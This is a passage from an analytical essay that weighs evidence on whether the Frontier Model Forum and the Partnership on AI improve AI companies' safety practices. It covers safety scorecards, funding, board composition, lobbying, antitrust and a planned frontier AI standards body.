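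| Average of members | | 8.8 | 24% | 2.07 |
| Average of non-members | | 6.0 | 14% | 0.64 |

Members lead on all three measures. The gap is widest in the index, where no non-member scored above D-, but companies also earn credit there for openness. All four members graded in the index answered the institute's survey, while Z.ai was the only one of the other five companies to do so. In the previous edition, two non-members, including xAI, ranked above Meta, which is a member.

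The most surprising result came from G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi. Its framework contains all nine of METR's elements and outscored those of four Forum members. But Stelling and colleagues did the scoring at SaferAI, a non-profit that, as they disclose, had helped write G42's framework. SaferAI presumably steered G42 towards what it looks for. Even so, a developer outside the Forum, with help from one small non-profit, wrote a better framework than Google DeepMind's.

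The index's reviewers found that none of the nine companies, member or non-member, had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the reviewers graded. The Forum had suggested running such trials periodically and not for every release, so its members were not ignoring its advice.

### Differences among the members

Differences among members can be larger than the average difference between members and non-members. On framework quality, the best and worst members are 16 points apart, while the averages for members and non-members are 10 points apart. In the index, Anthropic leads Meta by more than Meta leads Mistral, which ranks last.

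The detailed scores are more relevant to whether members share practice, because they show which members had something to teach the others. Amazon's framework, which has nearly three pages on matters such as encryption, scored 74 per cent for protecting its models from theft, while Meta's scored 10 per cent. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for the internal group that advises its leaders on safety, and Anthropic scored 10 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having a senior officer responsible for its policy, a post missing from the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic also got full marks for stating how often it would repeat its tests, which most companies hardly mention.

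A company that copied the best answer to each question from the other frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Several of those answers came from members and were public, so copying them would have required no confidential channel, and some would have been cheap to adopt. If the Forum were good at spreading practice, its members should have borrowed more from each other by late 2025. But companies revise frameworks only occasionally, and security staff may teach each other a good deal that never appears in a public policy.

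The scorecards also rank the members differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, because Meta describes possible disasters in more detail and Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language. The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, because it counts research and testing as well as promises. We can therefore learn little from a small difference between two members on one scorecard.

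### Why a higher average for members proves little

The Forum admits only companies with a record of putting safeguards into development, so its members could have better safety practices than non-members even if membership changed nothing. Suppose six developers score 80, 70, 60, 40, 30 and 20 for safety practice, and a new industry body admits those with 60 or more. If the body never holds a meeting, its members will still average 70 and the other companies 30, a 40-point gap that comes entirely from the admission rule.

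Now suppose the body starts to meet, and adds 5 points to each member's score. In the same year a government deadline adds 10 points to everyone's. Members now average 85 and the others 40. The gap is 45 points, of which the body is responsible for 5. To find that figure, a researcher has to compare changes:

effect of the body = members' gain − non-members' gain = 15 − 10 = 5

The Forum's other entry requirement, a frontier model, has a similar effect. Only rich companies can build such a model, and they can also afford evaluation teams. Frontier developers are also the first to need strong safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. All three belong to the Forum, but they also had some of the most capable models in the world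 and would have faced that decision whether or not they belonged.

In a simple comparison, selection made Responsible Care look worse than it was, but here it makes the Forum look better.

### Meta and Amazon before and after joining

Meta and Amazon are the only companies that joined the Forum after it was founded, so only they have a period before membership that researchers could study. But they joined on 20 May 2024, the same week as the Seoul summit, so any change after that date could be due to the Forum, to the promise they made at Seoul, or to both.

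Companies that made the same promise but stayed outside the Forum can help separate the effect of joining from the effect of the promise. In May 2024, neither new members Meta and Amazon nor non-members xAI, G42 and Cohere had a framework. By the end of February 2025 all five had one, though xAI's was a draft. On timing, the estimated effect of joining is therefore zero.

Members' frameworks score slightly higher on quality than non-members'. Meta and Amazon average 19.5 per cent on Stelling and colleagues' scale, and the three non-members average 16. Without G42, which had SaferAI's help, the non-members average 12. These averages cover only two or three companies each, and the score on a single criterion can move by 25 points at a time. If time in the Forum improved frameworks, Microsoft should also have done better than Meta and Amazon, which joined ten months later. It scored 18 per cent,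 the same as Amazon and three points below Meta.

METR's list contains the most promising sign that safety practices spread through the Forum. Only seven of the 12 companies on it say in their frameworks that they will try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it. Six of them are Forum members, and the seventh is G42. The Forum published its account of maximal capability evaluations in December 2024, two months before Meta and Amazon published their frameworks, and staff from the two companies may have discussed the idea in Forum meetings before that. But METR had already described the practice in August 2024 as common to the first three frameworks, so Meta and Amazon could have taken it from there.

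Amazon's framework is strongest on protecting models, but probably not because of the Forum. Much of this material describes security that Amazon already used in its cloud business, including an encryption service that it sells to customers. The framework's weakest point is that it sets no conditions for halting development, even though Amazon is a Forum member. METR compared the six members' frameworks and found such conditions in all but Amazon's.

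Meta has improved more recently. Between the winter 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, its overall grade rose from D to D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth. The reviewers noted that it was running more internal and external tests and paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Part of the rise in rank came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Meta's improvement also came more than 18 months after it joined the Forum, as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the Forum is not the obvious cause.

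None of these scores describes Meta or Amazon before it joined. Wang and colleagues' method could produce such scores, because its questions are published and need only public documents. A researcher could answer the 30 questions for Meta and Amazon using only what they had published by 19 May 2024, then compare the results with the December scores. Scoring Inflection, Cohere and Nvidia, which had also signed in 2023, in the same way would show how much companies outside the Forum changed over those seven months. Companies sometimes delete old pages, so the researcher would need web archives. Seven months may also be too short for much to change.

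Even this test could miss part of the Forum's influence. Meta and Amazon had to show a record of safety work to join. If either tightened its practice to qualify, the improvement came before May 2024 and would count as part of the starting point. The evidence the two companies submitted with their applications would help settle this if the Forum published it.

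## Money, control and influence on public rules

Budgets, board lists and tax returns are the better evidence of who decides what the two organisations work on. Scorecards can't show this because they compare what companies do. Under US tax law, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) business league, which promotes its members' shared interests. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity, which must serve the public and can receive tax-deductible donations.

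### What the Forum earns and spends

The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, nearly all of it from member fees. Its funding and membership pages don't state the fee, but the totals fit an equal annual fee of $500,000, which four founders would have paid in the first year and six members in the second. The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, republished by the website Siviq, shows that it received exactly $2 million in dues and was still owed $500,000 at the end of the year, which could be one company's fee. A sliding scale could also produce these totals, but equal fees are the simpler explanation.

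According to the same return, each voting member appoints one director. Anthropic therefore formally has as much say as Amazon. Any formal advantage belongs to all six companies over everyone else, so the appointment rules don't support the suspicion that the Forum serves its largest members.

In its first year the Forum spent $1.03 million and kept nearly half its income, mainly because it had hardly any staff. It hired its executive director in October 2023 and its next employee the following March. About 39 per cent of the spending went on staff, 20 per cent on lawyers and 16 per cent on advertising. Conferences and meetings cost $3,953, about a fortieth of the amount spent on advertising. This is weak evidence that the Forum neglected sharing practice, because members can hold meetings in their own offices and the advertising may have included recruitment. The legal spending is easier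 to explain, since lawyers have to check what competitors may tell each other.

In the two years its annual report covers, the Forum reported spending 55 to 61 per cent of its money on programmes and 35 to 42 per cent on administration. Even if it spent all of its $3 million in fiscal 2025, its programmes cost no more than about $1.8 million. The companies also pay the specialists who attend its workshops, and the specialists' time may well be worth more than the fees. The annual report doesn't break down that contribution by company. Even if fees and votes are equal, two or three companies may supply most of the expertise and so have the most influence over the texts.

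### Who sits on the Forum's board

The Forum's annual report lists six directors, one from each company: Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and a director of global AI and machine learning at Amazon Web Services. Four of the six have policy or public affairs jobs, and none of their titles mentions research or safety testing. The Partnership's first representatives, by contrast, were scientists.

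Specialist groups, rather than policy staff, write the Forum's briefs. But most of the people who oversee the Forum deal with governments for a living. They will be alert to how a recommendation might look in a bill, which gives them a reason to prefer loose wording.

No director of the Frontier Model Forum represents the public, a university or a campaign group. On its first tax return, the Forum counted four of its five directors as independent. On that form, "independent" means only that the organisation itself doesn't pay the director, so an employee of a member company qualifies.

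### Who can join, and whether anyone can be made to leave

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must meet three criteria. It must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record of safety, which means publicly acknowledging that frontier models carry risks, publishing guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, having a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, and supporting outside evaluations and research. It must also promise to take part in the Forum's activities and to fund them for at least three years.

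If the fee is $500,000, joining commits a company to $1.5 million. That would matter to a start-up, but a company that can't afford it almost certainly can't train a frontier model either, so the capability requirement excludes more companies than the fee does. Of the developers in the earlier comparison, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had no frontier AI framework and would have trouble meeting the requirement for published guidelines. xAI and Nvidia could meet it on paper.

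The membership criteria don't mention nationality or bar open-weight developers, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models when it joined. A Chinese developer would still face practical obstacles, because American companies are unsure what export control law lets them share, and because members use the Forum's channel to identify companies that copy their models. In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that DeepSeek had been accused of such copying (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). DeepSeek therefore seems very unlikely to be welcomed into the channel.

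Existing members may also control admissions. According to the tax return, voting members have the "exclusive right to appoint members", although this could refer only to board members. If it covers admissions, member companies decide whether a competitor gets access to the warnings they share.

Companies outside the Forum have had other groups to join. At the end of 2023, IBM and Meta started the AI Alliance, a group for open AI development with more than 50 members and collaborators, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face and several universities. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that none of the Forum's four founders had joined, and suggested that their Forum membership might be the reason. Meta joined the Forum five months later. The Alliance could write guidance for open models, but it had no way to get the other leading developers to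 share what they knew about attacks.

The Forum's published criteria contain no procedure for rechecking, suspending or expelling members. A company that dropped its guidelines after joining would no longer meet the entry requirements, but the Forum has not published what would happen next. The decision would presumably fall to the board, which consists of that company and five of its competitors.

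Expulsion would also hurt the companies that imposed it. If members pay equal fees, the Forum would lose a sixth of its income. The expelled company would stop receiving warnings about jailbreaks and attackers, but the other five would also stop receiving its warnings. A reckless developer's discoveries may be the ones the others most need to hear about.

The criteria are also loose enough that a member would have to behave very badly to breach them. At least four members have weakened their promises to pause, but the Forum asks only for a review process that "may" delay a release. In September 2026 OpenAI showed that its process could do this by cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary. In the same month Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing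 before release, which Fladgate called a first for a major model. The decision looks bad for a company that has to support outside evaluation, but Anthropic could still say that it met this criterion because it gave the model to other outside assessors.

### Who pays for the Partnership

The Partnership is about three times the size of the Forum. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows revenue of $9.0 million and spending of $8.4 million for 2024. Companies provided 53 per cent of revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

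The balance was different at the start, when Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported the Partnership with multi-year grants. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects the filings that show what happened to that money.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
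| 2018 | 10.2 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

The Partnership saved nearly $14 million in its first two years and spent $7.3 million of it, more than half, in the five years to 2023. A reserve gives an organisation some freedom, because a company annoyed by a report can't take back money it has already given. Contributions rose by 43 per cent in 2024, which produced the first surplus in six years.

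If companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's income, and that income was close to its 2024 level, they gave roughly $4.8 million a year. If they all stopped giving, the Partnership could cover the gap for about a year and a half, provided it could spend its whole reserve. Losing one company would do much less damage, unless that company gave a very large share. The annual report doesn't list each company's contribution, so outsiders can't tell whether the 53 per cent comes from a few founders or from dozens of partners.

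Philanthropic grants partly offset the Partnership's reliance on corporate money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* page lists a 2025 grant of $750,000 for a little over three years, or about $240,000 a year. The Partnership would need around 20 grants of that size to replace its corporate income.

### Rules that limit company control

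The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page describes three safeguards. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. "Primary" corporate funding goes to general operating costs, so a company can't pay for a particular project or conclusion. Directors approve the overall strategy but don't decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. The Forum has published nothing comparable, and as a business league it doesn't claim to be independent of its members.

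Equal seats mean that companies can't outvote the non-profits if each side votes together, but also that the companies can block a strategy they dislike. The staff who write reports have more protection, and they have used it, for instance to criticise OpenAI by name over its image generator. I would give that criticism more weight than the bylaws, since a rule on independence only matters if staff rely on it when a funder might object.

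The word "primary" allows other kinds of corporate money. In early 2025 the Partnership on AI announced a fund, launched with Microsoft, to support a new group of AI experts. This is closer to paying for a project than a general donation is, though it doesn't show that Microsoft influenced the group. The Partnership later set up an outside advisory council, partly to support its independence.

For most of the Partnership on AI's existence, its chair has also come from a founding company. Every tax filing from 2017 to 2023 lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair, and the *Annual Report 2025* names Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple. Directors from non-profits have held other offices.

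Any company or organisation can apply to become a partner, but the board must approve each application. Companies that join make an annual donation. The governance page describes how to join, but it doesn't list a safety record as a condition or explain how the board could remove a partner. The Partnership has a more balanced board than the Forum, but the list of partners in the 2025 report doesn't include Anthropic, one of the developers whose conduct matters most. The other five members of the Forum are all partners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat on the Partnership's board in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI.

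### Comments to agencies and testimony to Congress

The Frontier Model Forum says that it does not lobby, and on its first tax return it ticked the box for organisations with lobbying costs of $2,000 or less. But US lobbying-disclosure law doesn't count testimony to a congressional committee, or answers to an agency's public request for comments, as lobbying contacts, so the Forum can do both and still truthfully say that it doesn't lobby.

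The Frontier Model Forum lists five comments to US bodies between September 2024 and March 2026. Three went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance, or to the AI safety institute within it. They covered the misuse of powerful models, chemical and biological models, and a standard for testing AI. A fourth, on the security of agents, went to the institute's successor. Only the remaining one, on the government's AI Action Plan in March 2025, was about policy as a whole. The list includes no comments to the European Union or any US state, where the binding rules on frontier AI were being written.

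NIST's guidance doesn't bind anyone, but legislators and courts can later treat it as the normal standard of care. A researcher could measure the Forum's influence on the guidance by comparing a draft from before the Forum's comment with the next version, and checking whether other commenters asked for the same changes.

In June 2026, Google's vice president for threat intelligence testified beside Meserole, so two of the four witnesses came from the Forum or one of its members. The others were the head of a security start-up and an analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Meserole said he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", but he then made several requests that a legislator could easily turn into policy.

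| What Meserole asked for | What members would gain | What it would mean for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones | The Forum's own channel keeps its place | No direct cost, but they stay outside that channel |
| Clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share | Lower legal risk | The same benefit, if they share information |
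| Clarity about when the public can obtain what companies volunteer to government | Better protection for confidential information | The same benefit |
| Efforts to address adversarial distillation | Protection for their models and revenue | Higher costs for companies that train on members' outputs |
| Continued work on standards for managing frontier risks | Little new work, if the standards follow what they already do | They may have to write new policies |

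Most of these requests would lower members' costs. Only action on distillation is aimed at competitors, and it would mainly affect companies that break the terms of service of the models they copy. A broadly written rule could also affect researchers who do something similar for good reasons. Meserole didn't ask for licences, mandatory tests or limits on open models, any of which would have done far more to keep out newcomers. If the Forum wanted to raise rivals' costs through regulation, it mostly passed up a good opportunity to do so.

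Meserole's request about channels deserves more suspicion than it might seem to. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions, which is reasonable, but his own organisation runs one of the channels he recommended. A new public channel could also have included developers the Forum leaves out and let outsiders see whether sharing worked.

Meserole also stressed that the cyber abilities of the latest models were in line with long-term trends. That tends to weaken the case for emergency legislation. He drew a different lesson, that policymakers had been surprised by something they could have foreseen, and the evidence he cited supports that conclusion.

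### Have the Forum's ideas reached the law?

California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both rely on frontier AI frameworks, which the Forum says it helped to pioneer. This is weak evidence that the Forum influenced either one, because METR's work and the Seoul commitments both came before the Forum's first brief on frameworks, and legislators could have taken the idea from any of the three.

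Better evidence of influence would be the use of a term or distinction that the Forum coined, such as its "non-expert uplift" threshold, or a drafting record that cites one of its briefs. The Forum's annual report claims no part in either text. It does mention an event the Forum held at the Paris summit in February 2025 on harmonising frameworks and aligning global standards, so the Forum was in contact with the relevant people at the relevant time. Organisations rarely leave legislative successes out of their annual reports, so I take the omission as mild evidence that the Forum had no clear one to report.

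The Partnership claims more influence than the Forum does. One item in its 2025 report is headed "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice", but in the summary the Partnership says only that European bodies approved the code, without identifying a passage that it changed. The Partnership also says that a NIST report cited its study of how developers document their models. That claim is narrower and easier to check, but a citation doesn't show that NIST adopted anything from the study.

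The Forum's wording will most likely appear next in a technical standard. Meserole cited INCITS 594, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", a draft American standard dated May 2026. The Forum says it contributes to standards work, although he didn't say what, if anything, it had contributed to this draft. Standards are voluntary until a customer or a law requires them. If this one comes to resemble the Forum's briefs, the six members will already comply, while a developer without a framework will have to write one from scratch.

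Influence over public rules could help members even if they never asked for an advantage, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that meeting a standard costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $40 billion and 20 per cent for a company with $100 million. Legislators can avoid much of this effect by exempting small developers, as California did when it aimed its framework requirement at large ones. The effect also depends on the standard requiring something costly, which the Forum's own documents rarely do.

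### The antitrust question

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them, and weigh the benefits of others against the harm. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is fairly safe legally, since it makes the rival's product better. Agreeing on a common safety test is riskier, because the test may favour the companies that chose it. An agreement to release models later, or to improve them more slowly, is riskier still, because it looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

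In June the Forum asked only for guidance on what the law already allows. Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Fladgate, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. A waiver would permit coordination that might otherwise be illegal.

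Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position from newcomers. A month earlier, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) had reported his view that competition among developers of language models was "pretty ferocious" and that the larger risks lay in chips, power and construction. These views are consistent, because if competition between developers is working, a regulator has good reason to be wary of letting them suspend part of it.

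The positions AI companies took in September don't look much like those of a cartel of Forum members, though it is fair to suspect one by default. Elon Musk of xAI, which isn't a member, endorsed Amodei's call, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which is a member, argued that companies already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The Forum could hardly have organised a slowdown that Meta, the employer of one of its six directors, opposed in public.

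It is also unclear how much a waiver would add. The Forum's members have shared warnings since March 2025 without one, and Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models. Each would give the other access through its ordinary API and promise not to keep the other's data. Both companies evidently think existing law allows this. Legal doubt did reportedly limit what members shared about distillation, but guidance could remove much of that doubt. A waiver would matter most for an agreement to delay models, which is also where Ferguson's objection is strongest.

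Companies accused of shaping rules to keep out competitors have a serious reply, which is that the expertise is concentrated in the largest developers. Few people outside those companies have tested the strongest models before release or tried to defend them against determined attackers at scale. Rules written without the developers' staff could require tests that don't work. On this view, the companies that write the practices will unavoidably benefit from them, and a regulator who stops competitors from working together will get worse safety standards.

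I think the premise is about half right. METR compared the companies' frameworks before the Forum described their common elements, and SecureBio built the virology test. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated network for testing cyberattacks, which was hard enough that Meserole cited a model's success on it. But outsiders lack reliable access to the models, as the British institute found with Mythos 5.1. An antitrust waiver wouldn't give them that access, because antitrust law doesn't stop a company from letting a public body test its model.

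## Withdrawals, insider accounts and the plan for a new standards body

Participants in the two organisations attended meetings and read drafts that outsiders never see. Their accounts can help explain why a text was vague, or show whether companies acted on what they heard. But most of them worked for organisations that stood to gain from praising or criticising what they saw, and few could see inside more than one company.

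### Access Now leaves the Partnership

The digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership in 2019, writing that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding rules. It resigned in October 2020.

Access Now wrote to the Partnership's leaders that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the organization. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership, whose members held radically different views, would not support such bans.

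The claim about companies matters most for judging the Partnership. Access Now could see whether company staff listened in meetings and came back for advice, but it couldn't see their product plans or internal tests. Its letter is therefore good evidence that companies were not consulting campaigners regularly, but weaker evidence that nothing changed inside them. A year is also a short time in which to notice a change. Access Now had a campaign to promote, which gave it a reason to leave publicly. But it also gave up its access to the companies and thanked the Partnership for what it had learned, which suggests it wasn't seeking a conflict.

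Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, responded in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes a lot of time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As an example of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest overseen by the Partnership. She also said that its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those problems, but declined to name the companies.

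Lyons was better placed than Access Now to hear about changes inside companies, but the organisation she ran relied on those companies for money, and nobody can check her claims about companies she did not name. The deepfake contest shows that companies joined a shared project, which Access Now had not denied. Four months later, Finlay (2021) wrote in the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* that the Partnership had worked since its founding to meet the field's need for community, which Access Now had not disputed either.

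Lyons said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and had chosen not to take a position on facial recognition. Its partners included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology, and the ACLU and Amnesty International, which were campaigning to ban it. More than half of the Partnership's members were non-profits by then, but an organisation that works by consensus can't side with a majority against its main funders. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but the protests under way at the time, the largest in the country's history, are a likelier cause than anything the Partnership did.

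### Ochigame and the California bail law

Ten months before Access Now resigned, Rodrigo Ochigame published a harsher account in The Intercept, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership. He argued that companies promoted voluntary ethics to avoid legal restrictions, and that the Partnership helped them do it.

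His main example was Senate Bill 10, a 2018 California law to replace cash bail with risk assessment tools. These tools use data about a defendant to estimate, for instance, how likely the person is to miss a court date. The Judicial Council of California had to address bias in the tools, and in November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the law for the Council. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of such tools. They objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix, and so made the tools look acceptable. One colleague wrote that the presence of the ACLU and MIT "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", because no non-profit had any power in the Partnership.

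They urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave the Partnership. Ito privately shared some of their doubts. In an email to the investor David Siegel, he complained that "they water down stuff we try to say" about tools that don't seem to work well. Siegel had just proposed that search and social media companies set up a self-regulator like FINRA, and Ito replied that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups. The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

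Ochigame also described a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both said they had meant well. If accurate, the account is striking because a founder had good reason not to admit this. But the meeting was private, and Suleyman didn't respond to a request for comment.

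The Partnership doesn't seem to have answered the essay directly. The closest thing to a reply is the report that grew out of the disputed statement, published eight months before the essay. The Partnership's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), lists ten requirements for risk assessment tools and recommends that policymakers either stop using the tools for decisions to incarcerate or find ways to meet all ten. In the same announcement, Logan Koepke of the policy group Upturn said that, to its knowledge, no American jurisdiction was close to meeting them. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, told VentureBeat that no available tool did. Policymakers who followed this advice would have had to stop using every existing tool for those decisions, which is a much tougher position than Ochigame's essay suggests.

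His criticism still has some force. The report left open whether better tools might one day be acceptable, and Eckersley, in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, confirms that the group he helped to convene never agreed on this. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had promoted pretrial risk assessment, welcomed the report within days. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the principles and defended validated tools as a data-driven approach, which is roughly how Ochigame's colleagues had feared the text would be used. But the Partnership on AI also told legislators to compare the tools, where possible, with other criminal justice reforms and not only with the judges they would assist, which suggests that it did not see bias as a purely technical problem.

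Ochigame had interests of his own. He had volunteered with a prison abolition group, and he wrote after Ito resigned over financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. He disclosed both facts and quoted emails whose senders could have contradicted him. Still, he saw the Partnership from the position of one academic member. The emails show that non-profit participants thought their views were being diluted, but not which company, if any, asked for this.

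Quartz asked Apple, Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google and IBM whether they supported the report, and none publicly endorsed it (*Major tech companies want to remain anonymous*). Only Microsoft had let an employee speak for it in the announcement. A representative explained that the Partnership works under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from attributing what they hear to any person or company. The rule helps people speak more freely, but it also allows a company to belong to an organisation that condemns a technology while still working on that technology without the public noticing.

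Ochigame thought the Partnership was free to criticise bail algorithms because none of its major companies sold them. He pointed out that several of them competed in the much larger market for facial recognition. The following year the Partnership took no position on facial recognition. These are only two cases, and Lyons gave a different reason for the second, but they fit the account in which the largest members decide which positions an organisation will take.

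### Favourable witnesses

Most of the praise for the two organisations comes from people who could not yet have seen any results. When Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, said that membership would help it with "identifying and sharing best practices", according to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*. He was predicting a benefit, and his job was to manage Meta's public image. By September 2026 Clegg had left Meta and was criticising industry self-policing.

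The non-profit staff who praised the Partnership's 2023 guidance had watched people write it, so they could judge how open the drafting was, but their praise is poor evidence of what companies did afterwards. Koepke's praise for the bail report deserves more weight than most, because Upturn already opposed the way courts used these tools and would have lost credibility by endorsing a whitewash. He was praising the report's content, though, not any company's conduct.

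Meserole heads the Forum and knows more than any of these people about what its members share with each other. He is also the least independent of them, because the six companies fund and oversee the Forum. He is probably right when he tells Congress that members cooperate, but he could hardly say so if a particular member ignored the warnings it received. No evaluator at a member company seems to have said publicly whether a Forum workshop changed a test.

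### From Hassabis's proposal to the Standards Authority

Members' actions can reveal more than their statements about the Forum. In September 2026 three of its four founders confirmed or let it be known that they were planning another organisation to set safety standards for frontier AI.

The idea did not come from the Forum. In April 2026 a Lawfare writer proposed a federally supervised regulator modelled on FINRA. Lawfare reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight in June, and that Google's adopted the FINRA structure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed his own version in an essay. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that he wanted a US-led standards body to create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. It would cover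 American and foreign models, both open and closed, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. Industry would pay most of the cost.

Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said the heads of the other major laboratories agreed at a high level and he hoped to have the body running "before year-end".

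Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed only in part and wanted a government agency, closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day. The government seemed receptive to a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a 17 July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing the proposal.

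That plan stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a draft executive order that failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

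On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This was probably at least part of the cooperation that OpenAI's Chris Lehane mentioned that month. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies now intended to go ahead without government oversight. They had provisionally named the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

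The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

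The companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive of the new body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Their list of candidates also included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for a senior post and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, for scientific adviser. The working group had not formally contacted everyone on the list.

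At the end of September this was still a plan. A web page from October 2026 describes the Authority as already launched, which is very unlikely because a few days earlier it had no confirmed chief executive, membership rules or enforcement powers, and no announcement by the three companies is known. Almost every detail of the design comes from The Information's unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her outlet had not independently verified the report. On the record, OpenAI confirmed only that the three companies were working on a standards body.

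### Had the Forum failed, or prepared the ground?

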